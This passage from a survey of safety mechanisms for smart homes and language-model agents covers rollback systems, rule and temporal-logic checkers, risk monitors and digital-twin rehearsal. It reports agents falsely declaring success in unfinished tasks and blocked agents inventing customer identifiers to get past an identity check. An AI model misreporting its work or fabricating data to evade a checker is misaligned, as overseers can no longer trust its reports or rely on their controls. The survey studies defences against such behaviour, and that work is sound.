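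SafeHome uses labels from the user to decide when to undo a routine. The user labels a command "must" if it has to succeed, or "best-effort" if the rest of the routine can go ahead without it. When the resident leaves for work, for example, locking the door is a must command and switching off the lights is best-effort. If a must command fails, SafeHome cancels the routine and sends commands to return its devices to their earlier states, except for any that another routine has since taken over.

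Ahsan and colleagues concede that a small fraction of commands, such as running the sprinklers for 15 minutes, is "impossible to physically undo". In that case, SafeHome switches the sprinklers off or runs an undo procedure that the user has written, but the lawn stays wet either way. The dispenser is a harder case, because restoring even its device state would mean adding one to the count of remaining doses, and no command does that.

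The experiments tested the models on emulated devices, partly with routines based on records from three real homes. In a busy morning scenario, four people started 29 routines on 31 devices within 25 minutes. The eventual model was about as fast as usual practice, and its median delay was one-sixteenth of the global strict model's. In a simulated factory with 50 workers, its median delay was 23.1% longer than under usual practice, which is a small increase in return for a consistent final state.

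When a quarter of the devices failed, the eventual model cancelled more routines than the strict models but undid a smaller share of the commands in each. One reason is that it can treat a late failure as if it had happened after the routine. If the motor breaks after closing the window, the routine can continue because it no longer needs the motor. The share counts all commands equally, so undoing a lamp command counts as much as undoing a sprinkler command.

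*RASC* (Karanika, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, points out that SafeHome's guarantees also assume each action takes a fixed time. A heater takes longer on a cold day, and an obstacle can stop a door halfway. The paper's system, an add-on for Home Assistant, replaces the single reply to a command with separate signals for "acknowledged", "started" and "complete". Many devices do not report changes, so the system queries them at times based on their past timings. This took 44% to 89% fewer queries than querying at regular intervals.

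With these signals, a routine can include a fallback for each step that may fail. For example, if the bin gets stuck under the garage door, the routine moves it back inside before closing the door, because closing the door first would crush the bin. The device itself reports the "complete" signal, though, so the signal has the same faults as any other device state.

The group's most recent system, *Knox* (Menezes, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), tries to prevent safety violations instead of undoing them. It checks a set of routines against safety rules before any of them runs. This problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case, so Knox is designed to miss no violations but raises some false alarms. It assumes that the hub and devices never fail, so it does not cover the failures that SafeHome's rollback is meant to handle.

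### Restoring an earlier configuration of the whole home

SafeHome undoes what one routine did. *IOTREPAIR* (Norris, Celik and colleagues, 2020) instead keeps a history of configurations for the whole home and returns to one of them when a device develops a fault. It relies on a separate program to identify the faulty device.

IoTRepair records a checkpoint of all sensor readings and actuator states after each command that does not trigger further commands. It adds the checkpoint to its history only after a delay long enough for the fault-detection program to have detected any fault. The history holds one checkpoint for each combination of sensor readings, with a count of how often the same actuator states have accompanied those readings. If the same readings recur with different actuator states, the new states replace the old ones and the count restarts.

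To choose a checkpoint, IoTRepair usually ignores the faulty sensor and looks for checkpoints that match the other sensors' readings. In the paper's example, a presence sensor is stuck at "home", so the front door stays unlocked, while the motion sensor detects nothing. Two checkpoints have no motion. In one, seen 3 times, somebody is at home and the door is unlocked; in the other, seen 50 times, nobody is at home and the door is locked. IoTRepair picks the more frequent one and locks the door. A resident asleep upstairs would produce the same readings, but a locked door would do them little harm. Users can also have IoTRepair prefer checkpoints with devices in states marked as safe, such as an alarm that is on, or take the most recent checkpoint.

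Restoring only part of a checkpoint can make matters worse. Suppose the heater in the example home is off and the motorised window is open, and the chosen checkpoint has the heater on and the window shut. If the window motor has jammed, a partial rollback switches on the heater but leaves the window open, so the heat escapes. The home is then in a state that matches neither the checkpoint nor the state before the rollback. IoTRepair therefore rolls back nothing if any actuator that would have to change is faulty. As a result, a broken lamp can prevent the system from locking the front door. This rule also covers only faults already detected when the rollback begins.

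Norris and colleagues tested IoTRepair in a simulated home with 17 devices and 11 apps, and counted a device state as incorrect if it differed from the state in a run without faults. Their best scheme, which also used restarts and spare devices, reduced incorrect states by 63.51% when one device failed at a time and by 36.68% when there were several faults at once.

IoTRepair caused 22.84% of the incorrect states that remained in the single-fault test, sometimes by choosing the wrong checkpoint. So for every 100 incorrect states that occurred without the system, it removed about 72 and created about 8 new ones. These results assume a program that identifies every fault instantly and correctly, which no real home has. The measure also excludes what a device did before it was restored, so a water valve that returns to "shut" counts as correct even if water has already flooded the floor.

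### Correcting a state that already breaks a rule

MAVERICK, the system by Mazhar and colleagues, sits between the devices and every service that sends them commands. Each of its rules comes with a list of corrective actions, and the system does not try to return devices to an earlier state. For the rule "if the resident is away, the front door is locked", it blocks an "unlock" command from any service. If somebody unlocks the door by hand, which it cannot block, it sends a "lock" command.

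Their formal version describes a home as a tuple $(S, V, D, A, P, R)$. $V$ is a set of variables, $D$ the values they can take, and $S$ the set of states, each of which gives every variable a value. The actions $A$ consist of commands from software and actions by people or the environment. $R$ contains the possible transitions from one state to the next. The policy is a function

$$P : S \to \{\text{true}, \text{false}\} \times C$$

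that determines whether a state obeys the rules and, if it does not, supplies a sequence of corrective commands from $C$. The safety problem is to keep the home out of every state that breaks a rule and, if it gets into one anyway, to bring it back eventually.

The paper calls every rule-breaking state "unsafe", which differs from the unsafe set computed earlier for the tank. The tank could never leave its unsafe set without a spill, whereas an unlocked door in an empty home can be locked again. The definition also sets no deadline, so a system that relocks the door an hour later satisfies it, although a burglar needs only a few minutes.

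Mazhar and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such system and every rule-breaking state, whether the system can return to a permitted state. The proof uses Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape.

1. Take any Turing machine and build an imaginary home with one device for each cell of the tape. The device's state stands for the symbol in that cell.
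2. Add one variable for the machine's internal state and another for its position on the tape.
3. Let the policy permit a state only if the machine has stopped.
4. For every other state, let the corrective action carry out the machine's next step.

The home then returns to a permitted state if and only if the machine stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will stop, so no algorithm can decide for every home whether it will return to a permitted state.

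This proof requires a home with infinitely many devices. With a fixed list of devices and finitely many values for each, a computer can in principle search all the states, as it did for the tank, though the number of states is again the obstacle. MAVERICK's tool for checking corrective actions therefore assumes a finite home. It also assumes that devices carry out commands and report their states correctly, that no message gets lost, and that only one rule is broken at a time. Under these assumptions, it shows that some path leads back to a permitted state. Other paths may not, so in the terms that Med and colleagues used for reversible actions, the result is closer to "might get back" than to "sure to get back".

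In the main experiment, a statistical model of household activity generated events for a home with 70 virtual devices. MAVERICK took 10 corrective actions in 500 ordinary events and 70 in 500 events from a malfunctioning home, and all 80 were correct. The paper's text gives the rate as 10–14%, but the counts give 2% and 14%. Most of the corrective actions dealt with attempts to unlock the door after the resident had left. In a smaller test with a real smart lock, the system relocked a door that the resident had left unlocked. A thousand rules added only 5 milliseconds of delay per message, but they cut the number of messages the system could handle by a factor of 42.

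A corrective action counted as correct if the recorded state satisfied the rules afterwards. This test is sensible for a heater but weak for a lock, because a stranger may have entered before the door was locked again. MAVERICK can do little for the dispenser, since no corrective action takes back a dose. A rule would have to block the dose beforehand, but the rule language cannot refer to lengths of time, so it cannot express "the resident has been away for at least an hour" or the six-hour gap between doses.

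### One routine in two orders

None of these systems can take back an irreversible action, so its place in a routine matters. Software engineers have long cancelled multi-step jobs by running a compensating action for each completed step, in reverse order. *POLAR* traces this method, called the Saga pattern, to a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, and lists recent systems that use it for language-model agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found any form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and found that undoing effects on the outside world is rarer still.

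The pattern fails if an irreversible step comes too early. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip. After a failure, the agent can compensate by getting a refund for the flight hold and cancelling the hotel for a fee, but it cannot unsend the confirmation email.

Suppose an agent in the example home prepares for a carer's visit. It has to unlock the front door, dispense a pill and heat the room, and the user lists the steps in that order. Locking the door again reverses the first step, provided that nobody has walked in. The heating is compensable, because the room cools down once the heater is off but the electricity is gone. The pill is irreversible as far as the agent is concerned, since only a person can put it back. The table compares this order with one that leaves the pill until last:

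| What fails | Unlock, dispense, heat | Heat, unlock, dispense |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | Nothing to undo | Switch off the heater |
| Dispenser | Lock the door | Lock the door, then switch off the heater |
| Heater | Lock the door, but the pill stays in the tray | Nothing to undo |

The bottom row shows the only failure with a lasting effect. In the user's order, the dispenser releases a dose before the broken heater cancels the routine. If the user or the agent then restarts the routine, the dispenser releases another dose. Labelling the heater as best-effort in SafeHome would avoid the cancellation, but the room would stay cold. Moving the pill to the end, in line with Gray's rule of delaying real actions, prevents the second dose without making the heating optional, because no later step can fail.

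The new order works only if the agent knows that the earlier steps have succeeded, and an acknowledgement is not enough to show this. By the thermostat equations used earlier, the room takes 2.9 hours to warm from 18 to 21 °C, so waiting for the heating to finish would make the dose almost three hours late. The agent can instead wait for a rise of 0.2 °C, which takes about ten minutes and is good evidence that the heater works. If the dispenser then jams, the agent can switch the heater off, and the room will return to 18 °C within seven minutes. Heating before unlocking also keeps the door locked during the wait.

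Two problems remain. If the dispenser doesn't respond, the agent can still lock the door and switch off the heater, but it should assume that the dose has been released until the carer has checked the tray. A routine can also contain two irreversible steps, which cannot both come last. For example, if two dispensers hold medicines that the resident must take together, the second may jam after the first has released its pill. Checking both dispensers beforehand makes this less likely. A tray with a locked lid would help more, because the pills would drop behind the lid, and if one was missing, a person could still remove the other. Opening the lid would then be the only step that has to come last.

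## Experiments with formal checks around language-model agents

Moving the pill to the end of the routine only helps if the agent keeps to that order, and a language model may not. Several research groups have therefore put a separate program between the model and its tools. The model proposes an action, and the program checks it against an explicit specification, then permits, changes or refuses it. A shield works the same way but relies on an unsafe set computed in advance, whereas most of these checkers apply rules that people wrote or a language model drafted. The checkers also need a description of the current state, and the reliability of their verdicts depends on what that description contains and who supplies it.

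### Rules with a trigger and a condition

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions, and an enforcement. In one household rule, the trigger is the action "pour", the condition is that the target is missing from a list of things that may get wet, and the enforcement is "stop". If a user tells a robot to pour a mug of water over a laptop, the robot can fill the mug and find the laptop, but AgentSpec stops it before it pours. The rule still allows the robot to water a houseplant. Other enforcements require the user's approval, make the language model reconsider, or substitute a fixed action.

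The group tested the rules on a simulated robot, using hazardous household instructions and harmless counterparts. Without rules, the robot carried out 78.57% of the instructions in the category "breakage and dropping", 68.75% of those that would damage property and 15% of those that risked an electric shock. With rules, it carried out no hazardous instructions in any of the ten categories. Completion of harmless tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Evaluating a condition took about a millisecond, while an average run of the agent took almost ten seconds.

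The zeros are limited evidence, because the researchers wrote the 12 rules by hand from the dataset's descriptions of its risks. The pouring rule alone covers 96 of the 250 hazardous cases. The experiment shows that the language can express these hazards, but it doesn't measure how many a rule-writer would miss in a home where nobody has listed them.

Developers write each AgentSpec condition as a short function, which can use the user's request, the actions so far and the agent's latest observations. In these tests, the observations came from the simulator. A developer could easily write a rule for the pill dispenser that refuses a dose within six hours of the last one, but if the function checked only the agent's own actions, it would miss a dose that the resident had released by pressing a button.

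Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write the rules. For the household robot, these rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so few of their alarms were false but they missed 29% of the hazards. The paper also gives 95.56% as the share of hazardous cases stopped, which contradicts that recall. One rule, about things that must not go on a stove burner, failed to catch a kettle full of wine. Another, based on a vague instruction not to pour liquids with unsafe results, banned all pouring.

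### Temporal logic over a robot's actions

Many household constraints, such as "close the fridge if you have opened it", concern the order of actions. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) handles these with temporal logic. A person states the constraints in English, GPT-4 translates them into formulas, and an expert checks the translation. Software turns the formulas into an automaton that follows the robot's actions and rejects any action after which the constraints could no longer hold.

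When the system rejects an action, it also gives the model the reason. In the paper's example, a robot in the kitchen has to reach the toilet, but it must enter the bedroom before the living room and the living room before the bathroom. The model first proposes entering the bathroom and then the living room. After two explanations, it plans a permitted route that starts with the bedroom.

The researchers compared this system with simpler ones in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, with one to five constraints per task:

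| Agent | Navigation: tasks completed | Navigation: no violation | Handling objects: tasks completed | Handling objects: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told about the constraints | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Constraints in its prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

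With the constraints in the prompt, almost half of the runs still had a violation. The automaton removed most of these violations, and the experts' corrections removed the rest. The corrections also restored the completion rate, because a mistranslated constraint can block a legitimate task.

In a trial with Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, the system again had no violations and completed 98% of runs. When the constraints were only in the prompt, 34% of runs were free of violations, and every run with more than five constraints had at least one. The trial covered two tasks, and the researchers assumed that no formula was mistranslated and no part of the robot failed.

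In both experiments, the state consists of true-or-false statements such as "the fridge is open", which Yang and colleagues assume are always correct. The simulator supplied these statements in VirtualHome, and for Spot the environmental information came from a map scanned with the robot. The automaton checks only whether the formulas can still be satisfied, so it would let a robot open a fridge whose door will not shut again.

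RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots by Ravichandran and colleagues, also checks the plan after the language model produces it. A second, trusted language model uses the robot's map to turn general safety rules into temporal-logic constraints for that particular place. Experts therefore don't have to write rules for every building, but a translation error or a gap in the map carries over into the constraints.

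### Estimating the risk from earlier runs

Some harm builds up through actions that are individually harmless. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving for a moment doesn't break the rule, but after ten minutes it is too late to prevent a violation. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) estimates the chance that a run will end badly and intervenes when that chance becomes too high.

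The method starts with conditions that an expert chooses, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false values is a state. The researchers record runs of the agent and count how often one state follows another. The counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. In the paper's stove example, the agent went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, or 16.85%.

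A simplified chain shows how the monitor uses these numbers. Suppose that an agent in the kitchen with the stove on switches it off 80% of the time and walks out 20% of the time. Once outside, it returns in time in 70% of cases and stays away too long in the other 30%. Let $p$ be the chance of staying safe from inside the kitchen and $q$ the chance from outside. Then

$$p = 0.8 + 0.2\,q \qquad\qquad q = 0.7\,p$$

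which gives $p \approx 0.93$ and $q \approx 0.65$. A monitor that intervenes below 0.9 acts as soon as the agent walks out. One that intervenes below 0.5 never acts before the accident.

ProbGuard can respond by halting the agent or by adding a warning to its prompt. The researchers tried both on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

| Response | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
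|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented 94% of the unsafe outcomes, but it also blocked 82% of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. With warnings, the agent completed far more tasks, but there were five times as many unsafe outcomes because the model could ignore the warnings. Halting also has a drawback in a real kitchen, because an agent that stops with the stove on cannot switch it off.

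The estimates are based on little data. The researchers recorded 30 runs per task, but calculated that the household tests needed at least 530 to guarantee an error of no more than 0.1 with 95% confidence. In a driving simulator, with the threshold set at 0.7, the monitor gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning but also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and the average warning ranged from 15.84 seconds in the best scenario to 0.01 seconds in the worst.

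The state contains only the conditions the expert chose, with values from the simulator. If none of them covers what is in the pan, the estimate is the same for water and for hot oil. The chain also models the behaviour of one agent, so it may be wrong after somebody replaces the language model. Measuring how often an agent reaches a bad state requires runs in which it does. A simulator can produce many runs that end in a kitchen fire, but nobody can collect such data in an occupied home. ProbGuard assigns a small default probability to possible transitions it has never observed, which is safer than assigning zero but is not based on data.

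### A safe plan and an unsafe path

A robot can follow a safe plan in an unsafe way. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model interprets a safety rule correctly, whether its plan obeys the rule, and whether the robot's movements do. It evaluates agents but does not block their actions.

In the paper's example, a robot is cooking with an oven. One rule requires it to switch the oven off eventually. A plan that ends with "switch off the oven" satisfies this rule, and software can confirm that before the robot moves. Another rule forbids kitchen paper near the oven while it is on:

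$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{oven on} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{paper near oven})$$

The plan contains no distances, so checking it cannot show whether the robot will obey the rule. SENTINEL runs the robot in a simulator several times, merges the runs into a tree and tests the rule on every branch. These experiments used five trials per task, so the result does not cover everything the robot might do.

The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, produced plans without violations in 96.5% of cases, but only 15.4% of its simulated runs were free of violations. The two figures come from different simulators, and the researchers chose the second simulator's tasks for their physical hazards, so the step from plan to movement can't account for the whole drop. But some violations could not have appeared in a plan, such as when the robot carried a lit candle too close to toilet paper. The language models gave the robot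 raw coordinates to move to, and its controllers didn't check whether the path there was safe.

The state at the plan level is a list of object conditions, while the state at the movement level includes positions, which the simulator reports exactly. In the example home, a checker that receives "window open" from a device has an object condition, but it would need positions to detect whether the curtain is blowing against the heater.

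### Rules that lose their meaning in translation

A checker will enforce a wrong formula as faithfully as a right one. The rule for the pill dispenser from an earlier section shows how small the mistake can be:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(d \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{(0,\,6h]}\,\neg d) \qquad\qquad \mathbf{G}\,(d \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{(0,\,6h]}\,\neg d)$$

The first formula forbids another dose during the six hours after a dose. The second replaces one $\mathbf{G}$ ("always") with an $\mathbf{F}$ ("at some point"). It requires only some moment in those six hours when the dispenser is not releasing a dose, so it permits a second pill a minute after the first. Both formulas are grammatical, so both pass a syntax check.

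SENTINEL measures this kind of error by testing whether a model's formula is logically equivalent to a reference formula. Among models from 2025, DeepSeek V3.1 produced an equivalent formula in 84.5% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 82.1% and GPT-5 in 51.4%. GPT-5 was right on 99.3% of rules about the order of events but only 36.7% of rules about forbidden states.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck of the field. Its main evidence is a benchmark on which language models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, the standard language for such problems. GPT-4o wrote grammatical PDDL in 96.1% of cases but preserved the meaning in only 24.8%. The best model with extra training for the task preserved it in 34.2%.

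These numbers are out of date. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the stronger results in SENTINEL suggest that later models do better, although the two tests use different languages and tasks. Even at 84.5%, about one rule in six is wrong, and a home may have dozens of rules. Yang and colleagues solved this problem by using experts in temporal logic, but few residents have access to one. A resident could more easily judge a concrete case, such as whether the rule should allow two pills an hour apart, and software can evaluate a formula on such cases.

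### Contracts and evidence in ADF-EA

All the checkers above take the reported state as given. *ADF-EA*, a system that Huawei researchers described in September 2026 (Li, Liang and colleagues), is instead built on the assumption that a device may acknowledge a command and do nothing, or carry it out and fail to report it.

ADF-EA gives each device function a contract with four parts. The agent plans with the contracts, and a separate runtime program enforces them. The contract for a heating device in the experiments shows what the parts contain:

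- The conditions for use limit the target temperature to between 20 and 100 °C.
- The intended effect in the test is a temperature between 79 and 81 °C.
- The evidence requirement is three consecutive readings in that range, one second apart and no more than 20 seconds old, from a sensor that is separate from the heater.
- The interruption rules cover what may happen after something goes wrong, such as taking further readings if the check of the temperature breaks off.

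The contract distinguishes device state from physical state, so an acknowledgement from the heater never counts as evidence of heat.

The paper's main example is a robot that has to pick up an object, open a cabinet, put the object inside and close the cabinet. Suppose the agent asks to repeat a step. Whether it may do so depends on what has happened and on what the evidence shows:

| What has happened | Evidence | What the runtime permits |
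|---|---|---|
| The robot tried to open the cabinet | A valid reading shows that it is still shut | Another attempt, if the contract allows one and the allowance is not used up |
| The robot opened the cabinet, and later it closed | One reading confirmed that it was open, and a new one shows it shut | Opening it again as a repair |
| The robot tried to put the object inside | No valid reading | Looking again or stopping, but neither a second attempt nor closing the door |
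| The robot opened the cabinet | A current reading shows that it is still open | The next step, but no second "open" |

An agent that only sees a shut cabinet can't tell the first two cases apart. The runtime can, because it records every attempt and its evidence. Reopening the cabinet uses one of the robot's permitted physical actions, but it doesn't count as a retry because the first attempt worked. An agent cannot gain extra retries by rewriting its plan, calling the same function by another name or switching to another device.

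### Why an unknown outcome does not permit a repeat

Li and colleagues prove that no controller can handle every unknown outcome well. To see why, suppose the pill dispenser has no sensor in its tray and cannot take a pill back, and the reply to a "dispense" command is lost. Either the pill fell, or the dispenser jammed before releasing it and a second command would work. The agent cannot observe which of these happened.

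A good controller should never report a dose that did not happen, never release two doses, and always deliver one in the end. In the second history, where no dose has been released, it must resend the command at some point to deliver one. It has the same information in the first history, so it resends the command there too and releases a double dose. A controller that never resends the command avoids the double dose but leaves the resident without medicine in the second history. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a controller that is certain to resend the command in one history is certain to resend it in the other.

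The paper notes that this is a version of an old problem with remote procedure calls. The result shows what would solve it. A scale under the tray would show which history occurred. A dispenser that ignores a second command with the same serial number would make repeating safe. Without such help, ADF-EA gives up the third goal by withholding the repeat and not reporting success.

Even a reading that shows no effect may not justify a retry. The tray may be empty because the pill is still on its way down. The contract therefore needs a separate condition for repeating an action that rules out delayed and partial effects, and someone who knows the device must write it.

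The state in ADF-EA is mostly a record of the task: what it still requires, which effects have evidence, which outcomes are unresolved and how many attempts remain. The physical content comes from the readings and from contracts that people wrote for these tests. Li and colleagues prove that their rules declare a task complete only when its requirements hold, and permit a repeat only as a justified retry or repair. Both proofs assume that the contracts are correct and that the evidence is sound and still holds when the action runs. They state that these results do not guarantee physical safety.

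### What ADF-EA achieved in simulation

The main experiment sent the same initial requests to four systems under 17 conditions, with faults such as stale readings, readings from the wrong object and ambiguous replies. The task could be completed under 14 of the conditions, and the other three tested whether the system would stop. The comparison systems were ToolGate and Verified Tool Calls, which also check the results of tool calls, and a setup with no checker:

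| | ADF-EA | ToolGate | Verified Tool Calls | No checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with valid evidence, out of 14 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| The same, with no forbidden action on the way | 14 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Forbidden actions carried out | 0 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Of these, improper repeats | 0 | 7 | 11 | 10 |

This is good evidence that the rules work as designed, but weaker evidence that ADF-EA is better than competing methods. The team built the 17 conditions from three small tasks and ran each once, without a language model. It reimplemented the two published methods from their descriptions, and those methods cannot enforce some of the rules, such as a limit on actions for the whole task.

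In six simulated household runs, a DeepSeek language model had to put an object into a cabinet or box and close it. In three of the runs, the experimenters shut the container after the robot had opened it, and each time the agent reopened it once and finished the task. In the other three, the robot put the object inside, but the experimenters withheld the evidence of this. The agents made four requests in all to repeat an action, and ADF-EA refused each one. The agents then gave up without closing the container, which was the only step left. In a scripted run where the evidence arrived at the second look, the robot closed the cabinet without repeating any action.

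ADF-EA also prevented false reports of success. In a simulated task with a light, a door and a lock, agents without ADF-EA declared success in 6 of 18 runs in which they had not reached the goal. This happened with both language models tested, but never in a valid run with ADF-EA. The agents completed all nine feasible runs with or without ADF-EA, but one of the models needed 118 calls with it instead of 89 because it kept proposing actions that ADF-EA refused.

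A further test checked whether existing contracts work for new combinations of tasks. They did in five of six cases. The sixth required a fact to stay false. It was already false at the start, but the software wrongly searched for an action to make it false and failed before the task began.

All of these tests were simulated, including those with a robot arm. The evidence came from the simulator's own record of the world, and it was missing or stale only when the experimenters made it so. A real sensor can also give wrong readings while appearing to work, and the proofs assume that this does not happen.

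### The cost of blocking

Blocking unsafe actions need not lead to safe, finished tasks. Dantas and colleagues highlight a study of customer-service agents in which a checker blocked up to 94% of the forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The measure is

$$\text{safe success rate} = \frac{\text{tasks completed correctly with no violation}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

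When the checker blocked one approach, the agents tried another. They invented customer identifiers to pass the identity check, and when those failed, they invented more. The review calls this loss the "verifier tax" and suggests that a refusal puts a model in a situation that was rare in its training, where it makes further mistakes. None of the 38 studies tested that explanation.

The study used two fairly small open-weight models and one kind of task, and nobody has replicated its figures. The review rates the certainty of this finding as very low, meaning that larger studies would probably produce substantially different numbers. Seven of the nine main claims the review examines received this rating, including the PDDL translation figures and the claim that temporal-logic checks can achieve full compliance. The evidence for such checks is therefore no stronger than the evidence of their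 drawbacks.

Other systems have reportedly achieved full compliance without completing fewer tasks. Agent-C, which the review also covers, applies the rules while the language model is writing a tool call, so that the model produces a permitted call. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

*SOTERIA* (Mike He, Ankush Desai and colleagues, 2026), a planner that shares its name with the model checker for smart-home apps, checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. The language model writes its plan as a small program with explicit branches. A verifier then tests whether each call meets its preconditions, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every path obeys the rules. In one example, an airline agent's plan looks up a booking and cancels it if the customer made it within the last 24 hours. The verifier rejects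 the plan because no step checks whether the passenger has already flown, and the model has to repair it.

A second check runs before each call, since the agent may depart from its plan. If this check blocks a call, the agent still has the rest of the plan to guide it. Across 207 tasks and four language models, the agents complied with every rule, and on average they completed 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best competing method. A language model drafted the rules, but people checked them clause by clause against the written policy.

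These results differ from the "verifier tax" mainly in what happens after a refusal. The customer-service agents had to find a permitted alternative on their own. Agent-C's models produced a permitted call in the first place, Soteria's agents had a checked plan, and the robots with the Safety Chip received an explanation. ProbGuard comes closest to a controlled comparison because it tested halting the agent and warning it on the same tasks with the same threshold. Completion was 10.42% with halting and 47.74% with warnings, but unsafe outcomes also rose because the warning no longer blocked the agent. Agent-C, Soteria and the Safety Chip still blocked forbidden actions and added guidance.

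Other differences also favour the successful systems. Yang and colleagues made sure that every task in their simulator had a solution within the constraints. When tasks have no safe solution, a low completion rate is the correct result, and guidance should not raise it. Agent-C's results also come from much stronger models than those in the customer-service study.

Soteria and Agent-C worked on digital tasks, where refusing an action usually leaves things as they were. An airline booking does not change while the agent looks for a permitted alternative, but if a checker refuses a faulty command to close the valve filling a tank, the water keeps rising. A checker for physical devices therefore needs a safe action to take while the agent looks for an alternative, such as handing over to a fallback controller. It also has to predict what the water level will be when the next call arrives, so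 that it can choose between waiting and acting.

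## Experiments with predicting an action's result before it runs

Most checkers in the last section test an action against rules about the current state. They can stop an agent from opening a valve while the drain is blocked, but they do not calculate how high the water will be a minute later. A forecasting check first simulates the proposed action in a model and rejects it if the predicted result breaks the specification. Engineers build some of these models from equations and train others on recordings.

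### Rehearsing an action on a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular installation that draws on the installation's sensors to stay up to date. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, describes two things a twin offers a language-model agent: a representation of the current state, and services through which the agent can act. A safety check uses the twin in a loop:

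1. It copies the twin's current state, so that the rehearsal does not disturb the live record.
2. It simulates the proposed action on the copy.
3. It tests the whole predicted course of events against the specification, because a tank can overflow and drain again before the simulation ends.
4. It releases the command if the test passes. Otherwise it sends the agent the reason and asks for another plan.

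Suppose the agent in the example home wants to save electricity by switching off the freezer for four hours, and the contents must stay below −12 °C. The twin starts at −18 °C and uses the warming formula from the first section with $\tau$ = 15 hours. It predicts −9 °C after four hours, so the check blocks the command and reports the predicted temperature. The agent then proposes two hours, the twin predicts −13 °C, and the check allows the command. But if a worn door seal has cut the real $\tau$ to 7.5 hours, the contents will reach −9 °C in two hours, and the check will have approved a command that breaks the limit. Xia lists two limits of the approach: it depends on precise digital representations, and people still need to step in when safety is at stake.

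*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a system that requires each block of an agent's commands to run on a copy of a laboratory workcell's digital twin before any hardware moves. The simulation tracks discrete states, so it is suited to catching logistical errors. It could catch a command to draw liquid from an empty well, for example, but tracking discrete states alone would not predict that a liquid will foam over.

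In homes, a digital twin can also coordinate actions. Kumi, Lomotey and Deters (2025), in *Using Sentinels and Digital Twins to Secure Agentic AI in IoT Systems*, place one between the agent and the devices. An agent must lock a device, or reserve part of a shared capacity, before it acts. Such a reservation could keep a dishwasher and a dryer from running at the same time and overloading weak wiring. In tests with an energy manager for a smart home, the system reduced conflicts between goals and between simultaneous actions, with a total delay of less than a second. These results are not evidence that the twin forecasts physical outcomes accurately.

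### Two heaters that would not wait

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a version of the loop designed for industrial plants. One language-model agent proposes an action, a simulation predicts the result, a second agent looks for violations, and a third turns any violation into new instructions for the first. After a fixed number of failed attempts, a fallback policy or a human operator takes over.

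Their first experiment used random maps of operating modes, with up to 25 modes and 300 permitted transitions. The agent had to find a route from a faulty mode to normal operation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five corrections, while a small Llama model did so on only 30% of the largest maps. The check used the complete map, so the experiment tested planning, not physical prediction.

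The second experiment used two small laboratory heaters. A fan cooled one of them, and the agent had to keep their average temperature at a target. The baseline was a PID controller, a standard formula that sets the power from the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. On the real heaters, the average error was 1.03 degrees with GPT-3.5 and 0.76 with the PID controller. The researchers then replaced the heaters with a digital twin and paused it while the model planned. The error fell to 0.62 degrees with GPT-3.5 and 0.21 with the PID controller.

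Real heaters can't be paused during planning, which took 34 seconds on average and up to 73, compared with 12 seconds on the twin. The temperatures kept changing, so the readings no longer matched the plan, which led to more corrections and further delay. As with the filling tank, a check's simulation has to start from the state expected when the command arrives, not the state copied earlier.

The experiment also shows why the forecast should come from a separate program. Vyas and Mercangöz compared a language model's temperature calculations with the heater equations. The model predicted that the temperature would rise 3.7 degrees in 27 seconds, while the equations gave a rise of 0.5 degrees. One of the model's calculations left out heat loss.

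*From Detection to Action* (2026) adds a time limit to this kind of loop. If the agents find no safe plan in time, the plant's safety system takes over. This prevents endless replanning, but the limit must be short enough that the safety system still has a safe action available.

### Subtracting water from a forecast

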